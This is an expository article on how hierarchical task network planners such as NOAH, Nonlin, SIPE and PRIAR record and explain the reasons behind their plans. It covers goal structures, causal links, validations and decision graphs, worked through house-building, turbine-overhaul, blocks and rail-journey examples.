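# Capturing and explaining plan rationale in hierarchical planners

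## Hierarchical plans and the reasons behind them

A planner is a program that works out in advance which actions will carry out a task. A hierarchical planner repeatedly breaks a large task into smaller ones until only actions that a person or machine can execute remain. Its output is usually a set of actions and their order. Plan rationale is the set of reasons behind that output: what each action is for, which choice introduced it, and why the planner (or the person guiding it) made that choice. People who approve a plan, or change it when something goes wrong partway through, need those reasons, which a list of actions does not contain. Since the 1970s, researchers have built planners that store their reasons as they plan and programs that work out the reasons afterwards.

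### How a task becomes a plan

The technique is usually called hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) defines its parts broadly enough to fit most planners in the family. A state is the set of facts true at some moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (eff⁺) or false (eff⁻). Running an action in state *s* removes the facts in eff⁻ and then adds those in eff⁺, producing the state (*s* \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺.

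An action is also the simplest kind of task, called a primitive task. The planner must decompose a compound task, such as decorating a house, by replacing it with a network of smaller tasks. A rule called a method pairs the compound task with this network and with constraints on the smaller tasks, such as their order. The planner starts with an initial state and an initial task network. The actions in its solution must be executable from the initial state and must come from decomposing the initial network.

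The second test means that the methods contain a good part of the solution before planning starts. Georgievski and Aiello recount that, after a planning competition in 2000, researchers argued over whether supplying so much knowledge was cheating. It also means that some of the reasons for a plan are known only to whoever wrote the methods and were never available to the planner.

### Decorating a house

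Nonlin, a planner from the University of Edinburgh, produced project networks, the charts of jobs and orderings that schedulers use for critical path analysis. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) illustrates Nonlin with a method for the task DECORATE. The method has six subtasks, all actions. *Project Planning Using a Hierarchic Non-Linear Planner* (Tate, 1976), a longer account, gives their effects and the full house-building example.

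| No. | Action | Comes after | Makes true | Needs from the rest of the house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fasten plaster and plaster board | – | plastering finished | rough plumbing, rough wiring, air conditioning |
| 2 | Pour basement floor | – | basement floor laid | drains |
| 3 | Lay finished flooring | 1 and 2 | flooring finished | – |
| 4 | Finish carpentry | 3 | carpentry finished | – |
| 5 | Sand and varnish floors | 4 and 6 | floors varnished | – |
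| 6 | Paint | – | painted | finished plumbing, kitchen equipment |

The numbers are only labels (painting is number 6 and comes before number 5). The order is partial, which means some pairs of actions have no set order. For example, the method doesn't specify whether plastering comes before or after the basement floor. Taken on their own, the six actions can run one at a time in ten different sequences. This flexibility helps with scheduling, because each unnecessary ordering rules out ways to fit the jobs around the available workers and days.

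DECORATE is itself one of ten subtasks of BUILD HOUSE. Another is INSTALL SERVICES, which covers drains, plumbing, wiring, air conditioning and the kitchen. Nonlin starts from the single task BUILD HOUSE and goes round a short loop:

1. Take a task in the network and replace it with the subtasks of a suitable method.
2. Look for clashes that the new subtasks have caused, and repair them.
3. Go back to the first step unless every remaining task is an action.

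For the house, Nonlin's loop took 20 seconds and produced a plan with 22 actions. There were no clashes to resolve in the second step, because no action in Tate's small domain undoes anything.

A clash, or interaction, arises when one action would undo a condition that another still needs. *Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1975), a progress report from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), gives the example of painting a ceiling and a stepladder. The first half of the task decomposes into getting paint, getting the ladder and painting the ceiling, and the second half into getting paint and painting the ladder. Each half works by itself, but if the plan sets no order between them, someone could paint the ladder first and then find it too wet to stand on. Adding the constraint that the ceiling must be painted before the ladder fixes the plan.

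### Four questions that a list cannot answer

Suppose someone prints the finished house plan as a flat list. The steps near the end might be "finish carpentry," "paint," and "sand and varnish floors."

Painting is in the plan for three reasons. It is a subtask of DECORATE, it must be done before the floors can be varnished, and it must be done before the electrical work in INSTALL SERVICES can be finished. The third reason doesn't appear in DECORATE, and the list of actions includes painting without any of these reasons.

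Tate explains that Nonlin orders one action before another either because the earlier action achieves a condition for the later one or because the two would interfere if they were not separated. In the printed plan, painting comes before varnishing for the first reason, but carpentry comes before painting only because one of them had to be listed first. The printout does not show this difference, so a foreman who wanted to bring the painters in a day early could not tell which lines were safe to swap.

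The reason for ordering two actions can also lie elsewhere in the plan. DECORATE doesn't specify an order between plastering and the basement floor, but in the plan for the complete house, the air conditioning requires the basement floor and the plastering requires the air conditioning, so the floor must come first. Similarly, painting must follow the flooring because the plumbing and the kitchen come between them. Together, all these conditions reduce the ten possible sequences of the six DECORATE actions to two, which differ only in whether carpentry or painting goes first.

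Some planners also impose less meaningful orderings. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) uses a version of HTN planning in which a method's subtasks form a fixed sequence. One action may then precede another only because whoever wrote the method had to list one of them first.

One question about a plan is why the planner chose a particular method for a task. In the house example there was no choice, because Tate gave every task exactly one method. In an example from Rizzo and colleagues, a boat searches an island's coast for tsunami survivors, and the planner has two methods for exploring the coast. One goes round the whole perimeter, and the other covers only the stretch the boat has not yet surveyed. Which one applies depends on whether the boat has already explored part of the coast. The resulting plan is a sequence of moves along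 the shore and does not include the test that selected the method.

The reasons behind a plan show what else is affected when an action is removed. If painting is removed, varnishing and the final electrical work lose a condition they need. Removing all of DECORATE, perhaps because the owner decides to do it later, affects more of the plan. The air conditioning no longer has a basement floor, and the plumbing and kitchen no longer have finished flooring, but the brickwork and roof are unaffected. Someone with only the list of actions would have to work this out from their own knowledge of houses.

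### Causal, dependency and decision rationale

Wilkins, who built the planner SIPE, described plan rationale loosely in a 1988 book as "why the plan is the way it is". In the same book, he defined it more fully as encoding why nodes (the tasks and actions in the network) are in the plan, how they group into sub-plans that achieve a goal, how long a goal has to stay true, and how the levels of detail connect. Polyak and Tate (1998) started from this fuller definition in *Rationale in planning* and sorted its contents into three kinds.

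Causal rationale describes which action achieves a condition that another action needs. It answers the first question, and also the second when the ordering exists so that one action can supply another. Dependency rationale describes which parts of the plan depend on other parts or on earlier choices, so it answers the question of which parts fail when something they depend on fails. Decision rationale covers the options at a choice and the reasons for and against each, which answers "why this method?"

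Polyak and Tate's scheme fits these cases a little loosely. Wilkins's point about how long a goal must stay true falls under both causality and dependencies. Polyak and Tate agree with the objection that the two are hard to separate, but they do so to bring out their different uses. An ordering that repairs a clash involves both causality and a decision. The clash is causal, but when Nonlin finds one, it considers moving either action clear of the other, and often both are possible. A planner could fully record the causal reason for having an ordering without recording why it chose that direction.

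Decision rationale was also the kind that planning research had attended to least, by Polyak and Tate's account in 1998.

### Where the idea came from

Polyak and Tate trace causal rationale back to means-ends analysis, the technique used in Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver. The program looked for operators (now called actions) that directly addressed an outstanding goal, so each operator in the solution had that goal as its reason for being there.

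HACKER made greater use of such reasons. Sussman (1973), in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, built it to improve with practice. It kept a library of procedures for problems it could solve and wrote a new procedure when none fit. Alongside the code it wrote, HACKER stored comments linking each piece to the goal it was meant to achieve. It also protected subgoals once they were achieved, so a later step that undid one was detected as a bug. Polyak and Tate note that because HACKER had access to conditions, effects and intentions, it could trace a bug to its cause and fix it by reordering two steps.

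The first HTN planner was NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti wrote at SRI. Sacerdoti (1975) observed in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* that people think of plans as sequences because they execute them one step at a time, but that a plan inside a computer need not be a sequence. NOAH stored its plan as a "procedural net", a partial order of actions at several levels of detail, with pointers from each task to the more detailed ones that replaced it. In *A Structure for Plans and Behavior*, Sacerdoti (1975) argued that the structure of a plan matters as much as the nature of its actions for solving problems and monitoring execution. Tate (1983), in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN*, traced all later work on hierarchic non-linear planners to NOAH.

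NOAH's links between levels gave it something close to an explanation facility. SRI was using the planner to guide an apprentice through assembling an air compressor, and the apprentice could answer any instruction with "how?" or "why?". Asking "how?" took the system down a level, to more detailed steps, and asking "why?" repeatedly took it up. In the sample dialogue in Nilsson's report, the system tells the apprentice that the next step is to find a screwdriver. When the apprentice asks why, the system answers that it is to tighten a screw, and a second "why?" brings the answer that screws are used to attach the pump brace to the frame of the belt housing. The answers move up through attaching, connecting and installing the brace, then list the steps still to come, and reach the task of assembling the compressor before the system replies "ask the boss" to the eighth "why?".

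The joke is also accurate, since the top task has no parent and the system has no further reasons to offer. On the way up, the apprentice learns only which larger task each task belongs to, not why the brace comes before the pulley or whether something other than screws would have held it. NOAH could not have helped much with a question about alternatives anyway, because it kept none. Tate notes that it could not change an ordering once it had chosen one.

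### Recorded and derived explanations

NOAH's answers to "why?" are recorded explanations, taken from the links the planner created while it was planning. A derived explanation is computed from the finished plan and the domain model (the actions and methods, with their conditions and effects), regardless of what the planner actually did.

Polyak and Tate describe PRIAR, an early system of the derived sort by Kambhampati and Hendler. PRIAR reused old plans for new problems, so it needed a record of how the steps of an old plan depended on one another. Once planning was over, it computed a set of "validations", each with four parts ⟨*E*, *n*ₛ, *C*, *n*_d⟩, meaning that effect *E* of node *n*ₛ satisfies condition *C* of node *n*_d. In the house example, one validation would link the effect "painted" of the painting action to the condition "painted" of varnishing the floors. PRIAR gave each node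 three sets of validations, covering what the node supplies to other nodes, what it uses from them, and what must stay true while it runs. Nonlin kept much the same information in its goal structure, a table it filled in during planning.

Because the same causal facts can come from either direction, it often doesn't matter which one a system uses. The two can give different answers, though, when several actions could supply the same condition. A derivation may then attribute the condition to an action that the planner never relied on for it. The plan works just as well, so the derived answer is good enough for checking whether the plan is sound, but it is wrong as an explanation of why the planner included that action.

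The gap is wider for decisions, because a rejected option leaves no trace in the finished plan. From the boat's route and the two methods, a program could show that the method for a partial survey was applicable, but not whether the planner had compared it with another or taken the first one that fitted. The planner's true reason may well be trivial. Tate wrote in 1976 that Nonlin chose among methods "automatically and in a simple way", and in an example that Polyak and Tate made up to show what decision rationale might look like, the planner chooses what to work on next only by the order in which items arrived. A derived explanation of the same choice might cite a real advantage of the chosen option, such as a lower cost, that the planner never considered, and so make the plan seem better reasoned than it was.

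Recording reasons, however, requires someone to build that ability into the planner and decide in advance which reasons are worth storing. Deriving them requires only the plan and the domain model, so it also works on handwritten plans and plans from planners that stored no reasons.

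## Goal structure as a record of what each action is for

Tate chose causal rationale as the one kind that Nonlin would store thoroughly. The idea came from HACKER's protected subgoals through INTERPLAN, an earlier planner by Tate that produced single sequences of actions. Nonlin recorded the causal rationale of partially ordered plans in a table called the goal structure (GOST) and listed each action's effects in a second table.

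### Nonlin's two tables

The list of changes is the table of multiple effects (TOME). Each entry records a fact, a numbered node, and whether the fact is true or false after that node has run. DECORATE's six actions produce six entries, such as "painted" becoming true at action 6. The name came from NOAH, and Tate wrote in 1983 that "table of effects" would have been more accurate.

Nonlin uses this table to work out whether a fact holds at some point in the plan. In a fixed sequence, it only has to look back for the last action that changed the fact. In a partial order, an action on a parallel branch might run in between and change it again. Nonlin therefore collects what Tate called critical nodes, which could be the last to set the fact before that point in at least one permitted sequence. The fact definitely holds if a critical node that makes it true already comes before the point and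 no critical node makes it false. When the answer is uncertain, Nonlin can work out which extra orderings would make the fact hold.

The goal structure records needs. Tate's example of an entry, from a house-building task, is:

⟨supervised, scaffolding erected, true, 6⟩ : [4]

It means that the scaffolding must be up at node 6 and that node 4, the "contributor", puts it up. The scaffolding has to stay up from node 4 to node 6, and this part of the plan is called a "range". The list in square brackets can hold several contributors, any one of which would be enough, and Nonlin could go on planning without choosing one until a conflict forced it to.

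DECORATE has 11 entries of this kind. The numbers are the node labels inside the method, which Nonlin changes when it puts the nodes into a larger plan. The contributors without numbers belong to INSTALL SERVICES.

| Type | Must be true | At | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | plastering finished | 3, flooring | 1, plastering |
| Supervised | basement floor laid | 3, flooring | 2, basement floor |
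| Supervised | flooring finished | 4, carpentry | 3, flooring |
| Supervised | carpentry finished | 5, varnishing | 4, carpentry |
| Supervised | painted | 5, varnishing | 6, painting |
| Unsupervised | rough plumbing installed | 1, plastering | rough plumbing |
| Unsupervised | rough wiring installed | 1, plastering | rough wiring |
| Unsupervised | air conditioning installed | 1, plastering | air conditioning |
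| Unsupervised | drains installed | 2, basement floor | drains |
| Unsupervised | plumbing finished | 6, painting | finished plumbing |
| Unsupervised | kitchen equipment installed | 6, painting | kitchen equipment |

Looking up an action in the last column shows what it is for. INSTALL SERVICES has its own entries, four of which have DECORATE actions as contributors. Counting those, painting has two recorded uses and the flooring has three. The foreman who wanted the painters in a day early could also use the table to see that carpentry and painting can swap, because no chain of entries connects them in either direction.

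Varnishing, however, never appears in the last column, because no other action in the house plan needs varnished floors. Tate suggested that someone could trim a finished plan by removing every action that contributes to no condition. On the house plan this would remove the varnishing, the final electrical work and the landscaping, and repeating it would eventually remove the whole house. The suggestion works for problems that start from goals, because the table then has entries for those goals at the end of the plan. The house problem starts from an action, BUILD HOUSE, so its table has no such entries. Nonlin records the reason for varnishing in a pointer from each node to the parent task that introduced it. A complete explanation of what an action is for needs both the pointer and the table.

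### Condition types and responsibility

The first item in an entry is the condition's type, which the planner uses to determine who is responsible for making the condition true. Tate used a carpet layer as an example. Getting the carpet to the site is the carpet layer's responsibility, even if a subcontractor does the driving, so "carpet on site" is a supervised condition. The floorboards must also be laid first, but that is somebody else's job, so "floorboards laid" is unsupervised.

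A third type, usewhen, tests whether a method is worth considering at all. Tate's later example is a house-building method that shouldn't be used for a building of more than five storeys. Another example is a method for clearing a block by lifting off whatever is on top of it. If "something is on top" were an ordinary goal rather than a usewhen condition, the planner could put a block there just to take it off again.

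Only a supervised condition can lead Nonlin to add new actions. A supervised condition gets its contributor from inside the method as soon as the planner uses that method. A usewhen condition must already hold then. An unsupervised condition can wait until the rest of the plan is complete, and Nonlin can satisfy it only by ordering the node after something already in the plan. Tate warned that if Nonlin could also add actions for unsupervised conditions, the plan could fill with redundant work; for example, the carpet layer and the electrician might each order a set of floorboards.

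A reader of the plan can tell from an entry's type whom to ask about a problem. Suppose the plasterers arrive and there is no air conditioning. The entry is unsupervised, so the problem lies with whoever is installing the services, and the decorators can't fix it by changing their own work. Usewhen entries record the conditions that made a method applicable, which the action list leaves out. If Nonlin had planned the boat's search of the island's coast, and the method's author had written "part of the coast already explored" as a usewhen condition, the goal structure would show that this condition made the partial survey applicable.

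### Goals that another action already meets

Nonlin treats an action as a command to do something and a goal as a fact that must be true. Before looking for a method to achieve a goal, it checks whether the fact already holds at that point in the plan, or would hold if it added some ordering constraints. If so, the goal becomes a "phantom", which requires no action but stays in the network, and the goal structure records which nodes supply the fact.

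Phantoms proved useful when the Edinburgh group tried Nonlin on the overhaul of power-station turbines, a project described in *A retrospective on the "Planning: A Joint AI/OR Approach" Project* (Daniel and Tate, 1982). Two turbine components may lie under the same cover, and the method for overhauling either one begins with the goal of having the cover off. If the plan already removes the cover for one component, the same goal for the other becomes a phantom, and nobody removes the cover twice. If the first overhaul is then cancelled, the phantom's entry in the goal structure shows that the second overhaul depended on that work and now needs its own step to remove the cover.

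### Repairing a clash

A clash involves three actions. A supplies a condition to B, and C destroys it. The plan is safe if C comes before A or after B, so the repair depends on which orderings the plan already has:

- If C has no set order with either A or B, it can go before A or after B.
- If C already comes after A, it must go after B.
- If C already comes before B, it must go before A.

Daniel and Tate give the example of electrical wiring, which needs access to bare brickwork. Laying the bricks (A) provides the access, installing the wiring (B) needs it, and plastering (C) removes it. The wall must be built before it can be plastered, so C already follows A, and C must therefore also follow B. If C already came after A and before B, no further ordering would resolve the conflict, and the planner would have to go back to an earlier choice.

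More generally, suppose a fact must be true from A to B, and C makes it false because another action, D, needs it false. The ranges A to B and C to D must not overlap, so either B comes before C or D comes before A. If nothing needs the effect of C, its range is just the node C, which gives the three cases above. The planner needs to consider only these two orderings for a pair of ranges, because any valid sequence must obey one of them.

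Tate's procedure can also make repairs without reordering. If a condition has several contributors, it can remove one from the list and rely on the others. If the condition only keeps a phantom satisfied, it can remove all the contributors and turn the phantom back into an ordinary goal.

One of Tate's small test problems uses both kinds of repair. It has three blocks, here called red, green and blue. Red starts on green, and the goals are red on green and green on blue.

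1. Red is already on green, so that goal becomes a phantom, with the starting state as its contributor.
2. Green can't move while red is on it, so Nonlin adds an action that moves red to the table. This destroys the fact that the phantom relies on. Nonlin crosses off the starting state, makes the phantom a goal again and places it after the move.
3. The revived goal brings in an action that puts red back on green. This would leave green covered, but green must be clear when it moves onto blue. Here moving red to the table is A, moving green is B and putting red back is C. C already follows A, so it has to go after B.

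The finished plan has only three actions (red to the table, green onto blue, red onto green), and its goal structure has 15 entries.

The turbine overhaul sub-project usually needed more than 500 activities, which Nonlin developed at three levels of detail with about 70, 300 and 750 nodes. When only one order could resolve a clash, Nonlin imposed it immediately. It postponed the other clashes until the end of the level. By then, other orderings had always ruled out one of the two options, so Nonlin never had to choose between them.

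Daniel and Tate expected other jobs to be less convenient. In their house-building example, the plumbing needs bare brickwork and the plastering covers it. Doing the plumbing first may delay the work that follows the plastering, while plastering first means adding an action to expose the brickwork again. The better order depends on the rest of the project, including whether anyone is fitting radiators, and the goal structure has no way to record that comparison.

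### Telling a useful effect from a side effect

All of this depends on knowing which effects the plan uses, which NOAH did not track. If NOAH introduced an action to achieve a goal for a later node, it protected every effect of that action until the later node, whether or not anything needed it. Suppose pouring the basement floor also leaves the basement empty, and someone wants to store timber there before the flooring is laid. NOAH would protect the emptiness along with the floor and delay storing the timber until the flooring was laid. Nonlin finds no entry that needs an empty basement, so it ignores the conflict.

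Tate pointed out that NOAH's rule excluded a large class of solvable problems, and that it did most harm in realistic domains, where actions have many effects. The rule would also have been a poor source of explanations, because when NOAH added an ordering to protect an effect that nothing in the plan used, the only reason for that ordering was the rule itself.

SIPE took the opposite approach. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, describes a link called MAINSTEP, which connects a goal to the later node that depends on it. The goal must stay true until that node is executed. A goal that is an end in itself, as the varnished floors would be, gets the marker PURPOSE instead of a later node. SIPE also has precondition nodes, which work like usewhen conditions, and links between levels that lead from any task to all the detail beneath it.

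Tate objected that SIPE looked for clashes only on the main goal that a method's author declared, which was "probably a move too far in the other direction". If the declared purpose of the basement floor is to support the flooring, but the air conditioning also relies on the floor to keep the basement dry, SIPE could miss a clash over the damp. Its successor, SIPE-2, kept the distinction between main effects and side effects. *Can AI Planners Solve Practical Problems?* (Wilkins, 1990) states that SIPE-2 guarantees the main effects of actions wherever the plan needs them and ignores conflicts between side effects that the plan doesn't use. SIPE-2 also gained an equivalent of unsupervised conditions, because construction planning needed a way to specify that the wiring inside a wall must be finished before anyone closes the wall.

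### Causal links and validations

SNLP, McAllester and Rosenblitt's 1991 planner, reduced the same information to a triple. Polyak and Tate write its causal link as ⟨*s*, *P*, *w*⟩, where step *s* has *P* as an effect and step *w* has *P* as a prerequisite. The scaffolding entry would become ⟨4, scaffolding erected, 6⟩. As in Nonlin, the link marks an interval in which no other step may undo *P*. Later work used these links in proofs that a step belongs in a plan.

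Leaving out the condition type loses the information about responsibility. A link also has only one supplier, whereas a Nonlin entry may list several. A link therefore shows more definitely which action is being relied on, but Nonlin's list may be more accurate when the planner never settled on one supplier.

PRIAR's validations, ⟨*E*, *n*ₛ, *C*, *n*_d⟩, look much like causal links with the effect and the condition written separately. Their main advantage is at the higher levels of the plan. When Nonlin replaces a compound task with subtasks, it attaches the task's conditions to the first node of the new network and its effects to the last. The last node also takes the old node's number. If DECORATE had the effect "house decorated", the finished plan would attribute that effect to varnishing, the last of the six actions. The Edinburgh group had "a great deal of discussion" about whether such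 a simple rule was good enough and tried dividing the effects among the subtasks, but kept the rule because it seemed a natural way to describe tasks.

PRIAR copies validations up the hierarchy, so the compound task keeps a record of its own. A validation counts as a purpose of DECORATE if its source is one of DECORATE's actions and its destination is outside. There are four:

- ⟨basement floor laid, pour basement floor, basement floor laid, install air conditioning⟩
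- ⟨flooring finished, lay finished flooring, flooring finished, install finished plumbing⟩
- ⟨flooring finished, lay finished flooring, flooring finished, install kitchen equipment⟩
- ⟨painted, paint, painted, finish electrical work⟩

The link from plastering to flooring is missing because it begins and ends inside DECORATE. Anyone thinking of dropping DECORATE, or replacing it with another way of decorating, can see from these four lines what the rest of the plan would lose, without reading the detail inside the task.

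Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, built PRIAR on a modified Nonlin and treated the full set of validations as an explanation of why the plan is correct. To reuse an old plan, PRIAR matches its objects to those of the new problem and marks where the starting states and goals differ. It then removes parts of the plan that no longer serve a purpose and adds new tasks where a condition is no longer supplied, which the ordinary planner fills in. In the best cases in block-stacking tests, changing an old plan this way took between a tenth and a hundredth as much effort as planning from scratch.

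Kambhampati and Hendler objected that SIPE's repairs had no formal basis, so it was hard to establish which changes they could handle or whether the results were correct. Validations provide a definite test, because a repaired plan is correct if its validations are consistent. The test covers only the plan and the domain model, so a condition missing from the model would also be missing from the explanation.

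### Watching a plan run

The same ranges are useful once work begins. If a storm brings down the scaffolding between nodes 4 and 6, the entry shows which job is at risk and which one to repeat. If the storm comes after node 6 and no other entry covers the scaffolding, the plan is unaffected.

Daniel and Tate proposed a monitor based on this principle. It would check only the conditions in an action's entries before that action was carried out. An earlier SRI system, which controlled the robot Shakey, relied on an accurate model of the world after every action. Daniel and Tate thought this was less practical on a working site.

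SIPE had a working monitor by 1984. A person tells it what has unexpectedly become true, false or unknown, and it inserts a "Mother Nature" action with those effects into the plan. Wilkins lists the six kinds of problem that it then looks for:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| The event undid the main effects of the action just run | Achieve them again |
| An earlier phantom that a later node still needs is now false | Achieve it again |
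| A coming action uses a value that is now unknown, such as an object's location | Find out the value first |
| A later phantom will no longer be true | Turn it back into a goal |
| A later precondition will no longer be true | Go up a level and look for another way to achieve the goal there |
| Parallel branches no longer produce all their required results | Add goals for the missing results |

The different responses to false phantoms and false preconditions show why it helps to record the type of condition. If a cover that should be off is back on, someone can remove it again, but if a usewhen condition fails, the method itself is no longer appropriate, and restoring the condition might be absurd. SIPE also checks whether an unexpected event has already achieved the purpose of a later action, in which case it may be able to shorten the plan.

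Wilkins's monitor treats the person's report as correct and treats an action as certain to work whenever its recorded conditions hold. It doesn't include a way to turn a robot's camera images into facts like "the cover is on".

Reece and Tate (1994) gave the causal record to the agent that carries out the plan. As Polyak and Tate describe it, the agent detects when something has broken a protected range and can try to correct minor violations without going back to the planner. This makes it more independent in fast-changing settings. An agent with only a list of actions could not tell a minor violation from a serious one.

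### Limits of the table

A domain author has to write down each action's conditions before a planner can record which actions supply them. This is easy for toy problems with a few blocks. For a turbine, Daniel and Tate observed, each expert must select the important conditions, those likely to clash with other work, from everything that could be said about an action. Checking for clashes properly could mean comparing every action with every other. Daniel and Tate wanted a program to guide experts through the job, since people who know about turbines generally don't know how planners work.

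The turbine project included only the conditions and effects involved in clashes. These were few because the orderings written into the methods already prevented most potential problems. This made planning efficient but left a thinner record. Many orderings in the turbine plans had no entry to explain them, whereas in the house example every ordering inside a method has a matching supervised condition, so the table explains them all. An engineer working with the turbine plans therefore could not assume that two jobs could be swapped just because no entry explained their order.

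Even in the house-building example, the goal structure depends on which conditions the method's author writes down. Tate's 1976 version of DECORATE requires the kitchen equipment to be installed before painting starts. The version he published in 1977 omits this condition, so Nonlin would allow the kitchen work and the painting in either order. In both cases, the goal structure would accurately record the conditions written in the method.

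Choosing the wrong type can also leave Nonlin unable to produce a plan. This happens if an author marks "floorboards laid" as unsupervised and no other method lays floorboards, even if Nonlin has an action that would lay them. Marking a condition as unsupervised also reduces the number of possible plans. Daniel and Tate expected authors to revise their choices of type as they saw the consequences.

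Better conditions would still not record why the planner chose a method. Suppose a builder can install wiring quickly at high cost or slowly at low cost, and both methods end with "rough wiring installed". The table would have the same entry for the plasterers whichever method the planner chose, and it would omit the price, the deadline and the rejected option. Nonlin kept untried alternatives in case it had to backtrack, and Daniel's decision graph linked the planner's choices to the parts of the plan that depended on them, but both were separate from the goal structure.

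## Decision graphs that link each part of a plan to the choice behind it

A planner may choose the wrong method and not detect the mistake until much later. When a planner has several ways to continue, it typically picks one and stores the rest as a choice point. If it gets stuck, it returns to a choice point, deletes everything it has planned since then and tries another option. Polyak and Tate point out that some of the deleted work may still have been useful.

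Suppose a planner chooses a way to paint the outside walls of a house, then plans the kitchen, the wiring and the garden, and only then discovers that the painting method is too expensive. If it goes back to the painting choice, it deletes everything it planned afterwards and has to plan it again, even though none of that work depends on the painting method. To keep the later work, the planner needs a record of which parts of the plan depend on each choice. Nonlin's goal structure lists conditions and the actions that meet them, but not the choices that introduced those actions.

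### A locked door and a cancelled train

Philip Hayes (1975), in *A Representation for Robot Plans*, proposed storing a plan in a form that reflects how it was produced. Croft (1984) explains in *Choices Made by a Planner* that Hayes's representation has two parts. A plan tree holds the goals, from the overall task at the top to the executable steps at the bottom. A separate decision graph holds the choices that produced those goals. Each decision points to the plan nodes it introduced and to the later decisions that depend on it.

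In one of Hayes's examples, a robot has to push two boxes together in a building with four rooms and four doors. The robot has finished step j4 when Door 1 turns out to be locked, which blocks step j5. The system then works as follows:

1. It discards j4, which the robot has already carried out.
2. It looks up the decision that introduced j5, which is d2.
3. It follows the pointers from d2 to everything that rests on it: steps j5, j6 and j7, and a later decision, d3.
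4. It deletes all of these, along with d2, and plans that part again.

The new plan might take the robot to Room 2 through Room 4. Anything that didn't depend on d2 stays in the plan. To undo a decision, the system removes the plan nodes it introduced, removes the decision itself, and then recursively undoes every decision that depended on it. If replanning from there fails, the system moves up to the parent goal and undoes the decision behind that. If it reaches the top of the tree without success, the task is impossible.

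Hayes also wrote a program that planned journeys around Europe by rail, sea and air. Croft describes an example in which the program made seven decisions to plan a trip from London to Paris without flying, and the 16.00 train to Dover was then cancelled.

| Decision | Original choice | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | Go by land and sea | Same |
| d2 | Cross from Dover to Calais | Same |
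| d3 | Boat at 18.00 | Boat at 19.00 |
| d4 | London to Dover by train | Same |
| d5 | Train at 16.00 | Train at 16.30 |
| d6 | Calais to Paris by train | Same |
| d7 | Train at 08.02 the next day | Train at 21.00 the same day |

The 16.30 train reaches Dover at 18.00, just as the original boat sails, so the program has to choose a different boat as well. It also chooses the onward train again. Ordinary backtracking to d3 would have deleted d4 and d6 too, although the choice to travel by train doesn't depend on when the boat leaves.

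A decision can depend on several earlier ones. If it has no alternatives left, the system must pick which earlier decision to change, and Hayes had no general rule for this. In the travel program, the designer set the order by hand so that the program would change the time of a journey before its route.

### Daniel's decision graph for Nonlin

Lesley Daniel added a decision graph to Nonlin in 1977 to repair plans that failed while Nonlin was still making them. Hayes had wanted to repair plans that failed during execution.

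Daniel and Tate expected such failures because Nonlin settled on one option at each choice before moving to the next level of detail. A plan made of a few large tasks is only an approximation, so a choice that looks good at that level may turn out badly once the details are added. Daniel and Tate had considered keeping every option in a single network instead, but the number of possible clashes between options grew too quickly.

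The graph covers two kinds of decision: which method to use for a task (Daniel called this choosing an expansion) and which ordering link to add. A link may repair a clash or turn a goal into a phantom. Croft counts these uses separately and so lists three kinds of decision. Each has its own type of node.

| Decision | What its node points to |
|---|---|
| Decompose a task | The task; the decision that introduced it; the new subtasks; later decompositions of those subtasks; links that repair clashes caused by this decomposition; links to phantoms that rely on its effects |
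| Add a link to make a phantom | The goal that becomes a phantom; the node that achieves it; the decision behind each |
| Add a link to repair a clash | The link; the node that needs the condition; the node that supplies it; the node that destroys it; the decision behind each |

A goal that becomes a phantom also gets a node in the decision graph, like the one for a decomposition, with a pointer to any link it required. Every node in the plan points back to the decision that introduced it, so a user can start from any action, find the choice behind it, and then find everything else that depends on that choice.

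The nodes for clashes also make some orderings easier to explain. If Nonlin puts the plastering after the wiring to keep the brickwork bare for the electricians, the decision graph links this ordering directly to the plastering, the wiring and the bricklaying. With only the goal structure, a reader would have to work out the connection from the tables.

### Undoing a decomposition

Suppose the chosen method for painting the outside walls has three subtasks: put up scaffolding, paint, and take the scaffolding down. Another job in the plan, fixing the gutters, has "scaffolding up" as a goal. The painters' scaffolding already achieves this, so the goal is a phantom. Nonlin also adds a link to keep the scaffolding up until the gutters are finished.

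The scaffolding then turns out to cost too much. Daniel and Tate's procedure for undoing the painting method has six steps:

1. Trace everything in the graph that depends on the decision. Here that means the three subtasks and the link that protects the gutter work.
2. Delete these and put the single task "paint the outside walls" back in the plan.
3. Attach any remaining links from the deleted subtasks to the restored task. For example, if the scaffolding had to follow the brickwork, the painting task now follows it.
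4. Update the table of effects and the goal structure. Delete the subtasks' conditions and effects unless the restored task shares them. Also remove the subtasks as contributors to any condition that the restored task doesn't achieve. The gutters' entry for "scaffolding up" now has no contributor.
5. For every condition left without a contributor, undo whatever relied on it. The gutters' phantom becomes an ordinary goal again.
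6. Check for new clashes, because a deleted link may have been keeping two actions apart.

Nonlin can now try another painting method, perhaps one that uses a hired lift, and it must find a new way to provide scaffolding for the gutters. The parts of the plan for the kitchen, wiring and garden stay the same.

Undoing a link that made a phantom is simpler. Nonlin turns the phantom back into a goal and updates the goal structure and the graph. For a link that repaired a clash, Daniel and Tate describe either choosing the other ordering or undoing a decomposition that introduced one of the clashing actions. According to Croft, Nonlin only ever undid a decomposition.

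When no ordering could repair a clash, Nonlin had to undo earlier decisions. It used built-in rules to pick which ones, based on the type of the condition involved in the clash. If it was a usewhen condition, for example, Nonlin undid the choice of the method that required it.

Nonlin could also undo decisions because a plan was too expensive or too slow. Daniel and Tate suggest minimising

Σ cᵢ + *kT*

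where cᵢ is the cost of action *i*, *T* is the length of the project in days and *k* is the overhead for each day. For a power station, the overhead is the extra cost of generating the electricity less efficiently elsewhere, and it may be higher for a modern nuclear station than for an old coal-fired one. If a plan cost too much, Nonlin looked for jobs with plenty of spare time and replaced them with cheaper alternatives. If it took too long, Nonlin looked for jobs with little spare time and replaced them with faster ones.

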